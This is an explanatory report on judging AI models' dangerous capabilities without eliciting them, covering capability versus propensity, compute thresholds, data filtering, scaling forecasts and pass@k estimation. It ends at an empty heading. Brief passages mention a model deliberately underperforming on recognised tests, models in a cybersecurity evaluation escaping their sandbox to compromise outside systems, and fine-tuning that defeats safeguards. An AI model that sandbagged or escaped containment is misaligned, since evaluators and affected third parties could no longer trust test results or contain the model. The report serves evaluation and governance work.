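# What can be learned about an AI system's dangerous capabilities without eliciting them

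## What does it mean to assess a dangerous capability without eliciting it?

Assessing a dangerous capability means trying to find out whether an AI system could do something that people could use to cause severe harm, such as developing working cyberattacks or giving expert help with biological weapons. Developers, governments and outside evaluators do this, usually before a model's release. The direct method is elicitation, in which evaluators use careful prompts, software tools, large amounts of computing power or further training to get the model to perform the behaviour as well as it can. Indirect assessment is any way of judging a dangerous capability without having the model perform the dangerous behaviour. Evaluators may study how the developer built the model, extrapolate from smaller models, give the model harmless stand-in tests or examine its internal workings.

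Suppose a developer has just trained a large language model and must determine whether it can write working exploits for unknown software flaws. Such a flaw lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. If the people who maintain the program don't know about the flaw, they have no fix for it, and anyone with the exploit can use it on any machine that runs the program. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps AI developers comply with the EU's AI Act, lists exploit generation as one way a model could enable large-scale cyberattacks. The developer could test the model by asking it to write an exploit for real software. If the model succeeds, the developer learns that it has the capability but must then keep a working exploit secure.

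### Capability, propensity and risk

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model that can write exploits has that capability even if it refuses nearly every request for one, while a model that attempts every request but produces only code that crashes does not.

The two also behave differently in measurement. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula of educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

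P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's capability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success rises with capability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more capability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

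Now θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. One of the paper's examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. In tests on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. The propensities tested were mild, such as a preference for red over blue, so the result supports the distinction but doesn't show that anyone can measure a tendency to attack computer networks.

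Risk differs from capability because it combines the probability of harm with its severity. The European Commission's list of risk sources separates capabilities from propensities and adds a third group for the model's circumstances, including its access to tools, the number of its users and the amount of human oversight. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it loosens a constraint on a plausible attacker. Its biological examples show how far ability and harm can diverge. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage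 work itself. The gap between ability and harm is smaller for software exploits, since the whole operation happens on computers.

### How a capability can exist without being shown

Capabilities are dispositions, which are properties that consist in what would happen under certain conditions. Something can have a disposition even if those conditions never arise, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses "competence" for possessing a capability and "performance" for successfully manifesting it.

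Philosophers have long analysed a person's ability to do something as a conditional: if she tried, she would succeed. This is hard to apply to language models because it is unclear whether they try to do anything. A version for models therefore replaces trying with producing output that is best explained as directed at the task. On this account, a model can do a task if there are background conditions (a prompt, a set of tools, a way of selecting text) under which it reliably succeeds across many instances of the task when it produces such output.

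An evaluator can test the explanation by experiment. Suppose the model produces an exploit for a program in which a flaw lets outsiders write past the end of a 64-byte region of memory. If the explanation is right, the exploit should change when the evaluator enlarges the region to 128 bytes, but not when they reword the request. If the exploit stays the same when the region's size changes, the model was probably doing something else, such as reciting an example from its training data.

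This account clarifies several awkward cases. A refusal is not evidence of inability, because the model wasn't attempting the task. Training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it attempts harmful tasks, not how well it does when it attempts them. A filter that blocks every exploit before it reaches the user removes the ability from the product but not from the model, which matters a great deal if someone steals the model. The account works less well for a model that no prompt or setting could get to attempt an exploit. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability.

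The background conditions also need to include a limit on how much work the system can do. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a capability as the set of targets that a system can reach with a given amount of work. A model that finds one exploit after a month on a thousand processors and a model that finds one in a minute can both "write exploits", so the developer in the example has to decide which of these it is worried about.

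A glass is fragile because of its structure, and an engineer who knows that structure doesn't need to hit the glass to predict that it would break. Engineers can make this prediction because other people have broken a lot of glass. Indirect assessment relies on the hope that something in a model or its history similarly determines what the model would do. An indirect method of assessing exploit-writing also needs this kind of evidence, so somebody must have checked it against models whose ability they already knew.

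### What there is to examine, and how much of the model must run

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function made of layers of simple connected units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the model makes mistakes. These strengths are called weights. After training, the weights are a fixed set of numbers in a file. Together with the architecture (the arrangement of the layers), they determine what the model computes.

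Software splits incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. The model's layers then transform these numbers in turn. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and the temporary values it produces are called activations. The pass ends with a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, reflecting how well that token would continue the text. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities, selects a token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Writing a 400-token exploit takes about 400 forward passes, so a single pass over a request for an exploit produces activations and scores but not the exploit itself.

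It is therefore possible to stop at several points. Arranged by how much of the model anyone runs, the evidence on exploit-writing looks like this:

1. Build records. The developer's documents show how much computation went into training and how much of the data was code or security research. The model stays off.
2. Weights at rest. Analysts study the file of numbers, perhaps comparing it with the file of an earlier model.
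3. Activations on an input, with no dangerous output. The model processes a piece of flawed code, and researchers read its internal values without letting it write an exploit.
4. Harmless proxy tasks. The model writes freely, but on something like repairing a flaw or answering questions about computer memory.
5. The dangerous task in simulation. The model attacks a copy of some software inside a sealed network.
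6. The dangerous task in real conditions, against software that people are using.

Forecasts from smaller models belong in the same group as build records because they require running only the smaller models, not the new one. The methods are ordered by exposure to the dangerous behaviour, not by accuracy. Access also limits which methods evaluators can use. Examining weights and activations requires white-box access, which is permission to look inside the model, but many outside evaluators have black-box access and see only inputs and outputs.

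People disagree about what counts as assessing a capability without eliciting it. The European Commission defines model elicitation as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure their full range. The task need not be harmful, so getting the best possible score out of a model on a harmless quiz would count. If elicitation instead refers only to the dangerous behaviour, the quiz is indirect evidence and the line falls between proxy tasks and simulation. This second definition is more useful because a test that produces an exploit differs in kind from one that does not. Some cases are still hard to classify. A model that finds an unknown flaw and stops there has done much of an attacker's work, and an exploit for a simulated copy of real software will probably work on the original.

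Simulated tests can also affect real systems. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling a capability in or out means establishing that a model has it or lacks it. In both cases, a test result is a premise from which evaluators infer the conclusion. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that evaluators present scores as measurements when they are inferences. The usual practice of averaging correct answers assumes that a score equals true ability plus random error. But a model's errors are often systematic because phrasing, settings and surrounding context push its score in one direction, and repeating the same test does not remove this bias.

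This problem is manageable when the aim is to show that a model has a capability. If the model produces an exploit that takes control of the target, it can do at least that much under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound. It is less certain how well the result generalizes. A 60% success rate on one collection of flaws predicts about 60% on similar flaws from the same collection, but it may not predict the rate on real software, which isn't drawn from such a collection.

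A failure is much harder to interpret, because it may reflect a weak attempt by the evaluator rather than a limit on what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart give a case very close to the exploit example. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies tools and organises the work. It exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

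They conclude that evaluations cannot set any upper bound on capability. One large miss does not establish so general a claim, and they accept a lower standard for misuse by people, under which evaluators need only get more out of the model than attackers could. Evaluators could conceivably meet that standard if they can retrain the model and attackers cannot, but they lose this advantage once the weights leak.

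Failing a proxy task rules out exploit-writing only if success at the task is necessary for writing exploits, and passing it shows that a model can write exploits only if success is sufficient. Few tasks meet both conditions. A model that cannot follow a simple program probably cannot exploit a complicated one, but millions of people who can follow a simple program have never written an exploit. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) adds that a task thought to be necessary may not be, because there may be another route to the harmful result that nobody thought of. Scoring can go wrong in a similar way. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. Running a candidate exploit against the target and checking whether it gains control is about as sound as a test can be. A grader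 that accepts only the exploit its designers had in mind is incomplete, because it would fail a model that found a different one.

Developers nonetheless often want to rule out a dangerous capability. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on inability, the claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, develops such an argument for cyberattacks, moving from ways harm might occur to proxy tasks, then to test settings and results. The argument can fail at any step. Developers may also be unable to show either that a system has a capability or that it lacks it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra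 safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

### Could a look-up table pass?

Even a pass on an evaluation is open to the objection that it proves nothing about questions outside the test. A program could consist of a table that stores the right answer to every question in the evaluation and nothing else. It would get full marks without having any general ability, and its answers to the test questions would not distinguish it from a capable model.

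The worry is reasonable, since language models do memorise. GPT-4, for instance, had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects, which made a high score on it poor evidence of causal reasoning. But a table can hold only answers that somebody already had, so a model that writes a working exploit for a flaw nobody knew about can't have memorised it. Evaluators can also change the flaw and see whether the exploit changes to match. Even a table is dangerous if it contains one working exploit for an unpatched flaw in popular software, so the developer has reason to worry wherever the code came from.

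Still, no finite set of tests can settle the untested cases without some assumption about how the model generalises. The same is true of drugs and bridges. For dangerous capabilities, this limit matters more when a model fails a test than when it passes, because a model could recognise test questions and answer them badly while keeping its full ability for everything else. It would need only to recognise the test, whereas a model faking a success would need a working exploit from somewhere.

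## What do a model's training compute, data and documentation reveal?

Before anyone runs a new model, its developer can say how large it is, how much text it was trained on and what that text was about. This information takes very little effort to collect and lets people compare the model with earlier ones whose abilities people have tested, but it doesn't show whether the model can write an exploit.

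### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a language model, a good rough estimate is

C ≈ 6ND.

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, which are mostly its weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find out how to change each parameter, and this takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

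6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Some models send each token through only part of the network, and for these N should include only the parameters in use.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 20,000 of them would finish the example training run in nine and a half weeks. Real training runs reach only a fraction of full speed. At 40%, the same run would take about 24 weeks.

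### What a legal threshold is for

Lawmakers use these totals to decide which models deserve examination. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing explains that a May 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still lists the 10^25 threshold as in force in September 2026. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same number before his successor revoked it.

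The example model's training compute is 3.6 times the European threshold and a little more than a third of the Californian one, but its ability to write exploits is the same in both places. No one has found that danger begins at either threshold. Proposals for international agreements vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and in the four that specify thresholds, the level above which training would be forbidden ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

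Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and it rises with the cost of training, so a threshold mostly spares small companies. They estimate that renting processors for a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost about $7 million, on optimistic assumptions and for the final run only. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives a figure of tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler argue that exceeding the threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safeguards a model needs.

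The case for using training compute as a sign of danger is indirect. More compute goes with lower loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each link is imperfect, and the imperfections accumulate. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and compute and risk were connected in no other way, they would correlate at only about 0.5. That is enough to decide whom to question first, but not enough for a developer to determine whether a particular model can write exploits.

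A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as the industry grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The Commission may change the threshold and, according to the text that PPC Land (2025) reproduces, may also designate other models as posing systemic risk.

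### Why equal compute can mean unequal danger

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work. She points to small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion.

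Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 but took only about five times as much compute to train, because Meta trained Llama-3 on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Llama-3 took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Llama-3 still performs better with less compute, so ranking the two models by compute would put them in the wrong order. Hooker attributes such results to better data and better training methods, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

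Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", makes the problem worse because the student can end up nearly as capable as the teacher. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens to train a student with 8 billion parameters. Training the student takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10^24, since each token requires only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter. The AI Act's recitals suggest counting both, but the total is still below the Act's 10^25 threshold unless the teacher's own training is also counted. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes the same way of staying under the threshold. It adds that this may not work legally, because the Act also allows regulators to classify models by benchmarks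 and other indicators.

Reinforcement learning adds capability by having the model attempt tasks and strengthening whatever led to success. Heim and Koessler recommended excluding this and other later training from the compute count, because it usually took around 1% of the compute of the main run and developers repeat it many times. But they also cited estimates that improvements after the main run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's recitals and SB 53 both include later training in the total, but the total doesn't show what the model practised. A developer could spend the same 10^24 FLOP rewarding a model for good summaries or for working exploits.

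Users can also buy performance after training is over, by letting a model reason at length or try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

provided the attempts are independent. A model that writes a working exploit 1% of the time has a 95% chance of producing one in 300 attempts. An attacker can find the one that works by running them all. Even at a million tokens per attempt, the 400-billion-parameter model would use only about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/150,000 of its training compute. Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might in this way match one that needed 10^26 to succeed in a single pass, and finds that none of the threshold regimes he surveys takes account of computation at the time of use.

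### Whether the filter is still worth having

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker gives too little attention to what thresholds are meant to do. They seem to be right, because much of her evidence shows that compute is a bad measure of danger, which they accept. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves. If crossing a threshold leads to registration, a mistake creates some unnecessary paperwork.

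That reply addresses harmless models above the threshold, but not dangerous models below it, which the filter would let through unexamined. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the newsletter Transformer, answers that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear there first. This is plausible, but it concerns only the first appearance of a capability. If better methods halved the compute needed for exploit-writing every year, an ability that first appeared at 10^26 FLOP would be available at 10^25 a little over three years later. A threshold that caught the first such model would miss these later ones unless someone lowered it.

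Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one set automatically at a percentile of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in an index. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission's research centre, keep compute as the trigger but propose reviewing the threshold regularly. They would also have developers notify regulators when they commit resources to a training run, before the model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise treats the evasion routes as gaps that lawmakers can close. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but if every developer doubled its compute and every model became more dangerous, the same proportion would still be exempt.

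Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a broader objection to compute thresholds in *The LLM Mirage*. They cite small models with millions of parameters that the Ukrainian military runs on modest hardware, and a dataset for training a system to recognise radar and missile equipment on naval destroyers. These are good examples of danger without much compute, but weaker evidence against the AI Act's threshold, which is for general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler expect other rules to deal with specialised systems. The objection has more force for a model that can write exploits, because a developer could specialise a modest language model in programming and stay well below the threshold.

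A company that can test its own models has little need to guess from training compute which ones to test, as OpenAI's practice shows. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it complies with the Californian and European rules, relies on the compute thresholds in those rules. But its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its own approach to severe risks, doesn't depend on them.

### What missing training data can show

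Training data bears more directly on particular capabilities than compute does. If a developer's records show that a model trained on thousands of published exploits, the model may well be able to write one. A gap in the data could be even more informative, because it might help show that a model lacks a capability, which is much harder to establish by testing than showing that it has one. A model can't recall a fact that appeared nowhere in its training, though it might be able to work it out.

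In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of the European threshold.

To find the material, the researchers had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then flagged any training document that contained two or more of these terms. The stricter filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A weaker filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which could restore harmless ones.

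The team measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, chosen to be harmless. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing among four options should score 25%, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the team saw no loss of general ability.

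The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here text of the kind they had removed. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which try to suppress knowledge in a finished model, typically fail within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, but didn't make the filtered models any more knowledgeable about the removed topics.

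This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden. But the experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two processors and used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training. A government or a large criminal group could run a much longer attack.

Models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they had still learned from the rest of the training data how to read a passage and use it. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models resist these questions, but fine-tuning combined with providing the abstracts defeated every defence the team tried.

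A model with a search tool may give an attacker only limited extra help, since the attacker could search directly. This is reassuring when the attacker needs a single fact, but less so when the attacker must combine information from fifty papers, which a more capable model might do well and a novice couldn't.

The Arc Institute also filtered the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaving out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, including people). Evo 2 predicted the sequences of such viruses poorly. James Black and colleagues later fine-tuned it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also identify variants of the Covid virus that escape immunity, but only slightly better than chance (it scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). The recovery was partial,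 but it shows that gaps in the original training data don't establish what a model can do after someone else trains it further. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download.

Filtering training data would probably be weaker evidence about a model's ability to write exploits. A developer could remove published exploits and security research from the data, but writing exploits also requires understanding memory, compilers and debugging, which a model needs to be good at ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to prevent a model from writing exploits might also leave it too poor at programming to be useful.

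### Checking what a developer declares

All these inferences depend on developers' declarations being true and detailed enough to use. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had specified exactly what or how much they removed, or how they checked the result. The AI Act now requires developers to document their models and publish summaries of the training content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission began to enforce these requirements in August 2026. Even an accurate summary of a large collection of code might not show how much of it dealt with memory flaws.

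The Commission can also now evaluate models itself and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

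Compute is the easier of the two to check. Heim and Koessler note that companies renting out processors can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, but the provider's records show 20,000 A100s in use for 24 weeks. If the declaration were correct, the processors would have run at about a tenth of their full speed. There might be an innocent explanation, such as abandoned experiments, but an inspector would know to ask about the discrepancy.

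This check is weaker when the developer owns its data centres, because it keeps the records itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also warns that a developer could split one large run into many smaller jobs, which would be hard to connect without records that cover separate clusters over time. The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* gives training spread across locations as another reason to doubt that compute thresholds can work.

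Checking data is harder because a small amount may matter. If a fraction f of the documents is forbidden, an auditor who reads n documents at random will find no forbidden ones with probability (1 − f)^n. When one document in a million is forbidden, a sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, and the auditor would need to read about three million for a 95% chance of finding one. Software can scan the whole collection instead. O'Brien and colleagues' complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, so computing time is not a major obstacle, but an automatic scan finds only what its designers knew to look for.

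A clean collection proves little unless the developer trained the model on it. To test this, an auditor could take a copy of the model saved partway through training, repeat the next stretch of the run with the declared data, and compare the resulting weights with the next saved copy. The developer would have to share its data, code and intermediate weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. The auditor still couldn't rule out later fine-tuning without an unbroken record from the start of training to the released model, which only the developer can keep.

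## Can dangerous capabilities be forecast from smaller or earlier models?

A developer can estimate how well a larger model will score on a test before that model exists by fitting a trend to its smaller models' scores and the compute used to train them, then extending the trend. This method is called scaling extrapolation.

### From compute to task success

The usual forecast has two steps. The first predicts the new model's loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe the most widely used formula, which in the notation of the 6ND rule is

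L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to smaller training runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because nobody could predict every word of a text. If the developer divides its compute well between a bigger model and more text, the loss above E falls as a power of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of it.

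The second step converts loss into a success rate on some task, using an S-shaped curve. As loss falls, the success rate on a difficult task stays near zero at first, then rises steeply, and levels off near 100%. The logistic function σ from the educational-testing formula has this shape.

Over a short range of compute, loss falls in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so a developer can leave loss out and fit the S-curve to compute directly. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. On a logistic curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same factor. Equivalently, it adds the same amount to the log-odds,

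log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the success rate.

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can exploit 5% of a set of software flaws, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can exploit 20%. The log-odds of success are −2.94 and −1.39, a rise of 1.56. If the log-odds rise by the same amount again at 10^26 FLOP, they reach 0.17, a success rate of about 54%.

This forecast is sensitive to chance in the smaller model's score. If the set contains 100 flaws, 5% means five successes, and luck could easily have made it three or eight. The forecast would be about 67% if the smaller model had scored 3%, and about 42% if it had scored 8%. A lower first score raises the forecast because it makes the line through the two scores steeper. The developer also needs at least a third model to check whether the curve has the right shape, since a straight line on the log-odds scale passes through any two points.

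### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the small models. If exploit-writing behaved like this, a developer could see several generations of models score zero on it and then train one that could break into many systems.

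Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will produce a correct answer about 1% of the time. At 90% per token, this rises to 12%, and at 95%, to 36%. Steady improvement per token can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues explained why multiple-choice scores were still hard to predict. A model picks the right option only if it gives that option a higher probability than the wrong ones, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

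Lourie and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen measure removes some but not all of the irregularity, and their earlier work found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. For exploits, the all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters, because an exploit with one wrong memory address usually just crashes the program. A smoother measure could still serve as a warning that working exploits are coming.

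### How far ahead the curves hold

Researchers can check a forecasting method by backtesting, which means using only the cheaper models to predict a more expensive one whose score they already know. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, did this with the Pythia models, a family of eight that range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested copies saved at different points in training on 128 school-level maths problems and 128 competition problems. To these results they fitted the curve

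−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α,

where C is training compute and pass@k is the fraction of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. E₀, C₀ and α are constants that they fitted separately for each k.

The target was the largest model at the end of its training, which took about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. On the school-level problems, forecasts for one attempt or 100 attempts were reliable if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models trained with at least about a thirtieth. At one and 100 attempts, the error settled at around 10% of −log(pass@k). An error of that size would put the forecast for a true success rate of 10% between about 8% and 13%.

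A large developer can afford a test run with a hundredth of the compute, which would be 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the 400-billion-parameter example model. But the backtest used harmless maths and a target model trained with less than a thousandth of the example model's compute, so the limit of two orders of magnitude may not hold for exploits.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried replacing compute with the probability that each model assigned to an existing correct solution. The forecasts were about as accurate overall, but the constants in the fitted curve were far more stable, staying nearly the same even when the largest model in the fit had 100,000 times less compute than the target. A developer could use this approach to measure how probable a known exploit is without letting any model write one. But training a model to refuse would lower the probability without removing the ability, and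 a model might be good at writing exploits that look nothing like the known one.

Much smaller models can also produce usable curves, but only if developers try many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that they choose before training. Lourie and colleagues fitted the loss formula to models with between 4 and 34 million parameters. With four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no curve. With 64, the curve was clear but extrapolated poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate. It then held for a model with 268 million parameters, about eight times the largest in the fit. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, that is about 64 times the compute, not far from the limit that Schaeffer and colleagues found. For still larger models, fits to different samples of runs gave very different predictions, mainly because their estimates of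 E differed.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, but they stress that this holds only if the training data stays the same. Developers change their data from one generation to the next. If a developer added a large collection of security research to the training data, the new model might be much better at exploits than an older model with the same loss.

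### When the smaller models almost never succeed

A more basic problem is that the smaller models may fail every task. A score of zero has no finite log-odds, so there is no trend to fit. Evaluators can sometimes get around this by running a model many times to find rare successes, but thousands of attempts at every task are expensive.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the result of many attempts from fewer. The average success rate alone isn't enough for this estimate. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts to exploit a set of flaws. If every flaw is equally hard, 300 attempts at each would exploit about 95% of them. If the model always succeeds on one flaw in a hundred and never on the others, 300 attempts at each would exploit only 1%.

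They therefore estimate how difficulty varies across problems. They assume that success rates on different problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. They choose the two numbers that make the observed successes and failures most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the resulting distribution to predict the fraction of problems the model would solve in k attempts. They also make more of the attempts on the hardest problems, since these determine the fraction solved when k is large.

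The researchers tested the method on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from programming contests, mathematics and a set of harmful requests. Its predictions were closer to the true results than those of earlier methods. One earlier method, which fits a straight line to logarithms, sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems.

This method has limits for a developer worried about exploits. The data can't test predictions about success rates below one in 10,000. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model with access to the target program can use the error message from a failed exploit to correct its next attempt. Finally, the method requires attempts by the model in question, so for a dangerous task it reduces the elicitation needed but doesn't replace it.

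### Forecasting the best that later training can achieve

The developer also needs to know what a model could do if other people trained it further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the upper limit of models' scores instead of the average. They collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested about 2,000 more. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve that 98% of models with a given amount of initial training compute should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves reach 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult competition maths.

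They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four benchmarks, the fraction of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On competition maths, more than the intended 2% of newer models scored above the curve, because methods for training models after their initial training kept improving. Models with only this initial training were already near the curve on knowledge tests, but well below it on maths.

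Exploit-writing is probably more like maths than a test of knowledge, since it takes many steps of reasoning and a program can check the result. If so, an upper limit estimated from last year's models would be too low for this year's. Zhang and colleagues also compared the periods only over ranges of compute that both covered, so the four good results show that the curves hold over time, but not that they extend to larger models.

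### Forecasting from release dates

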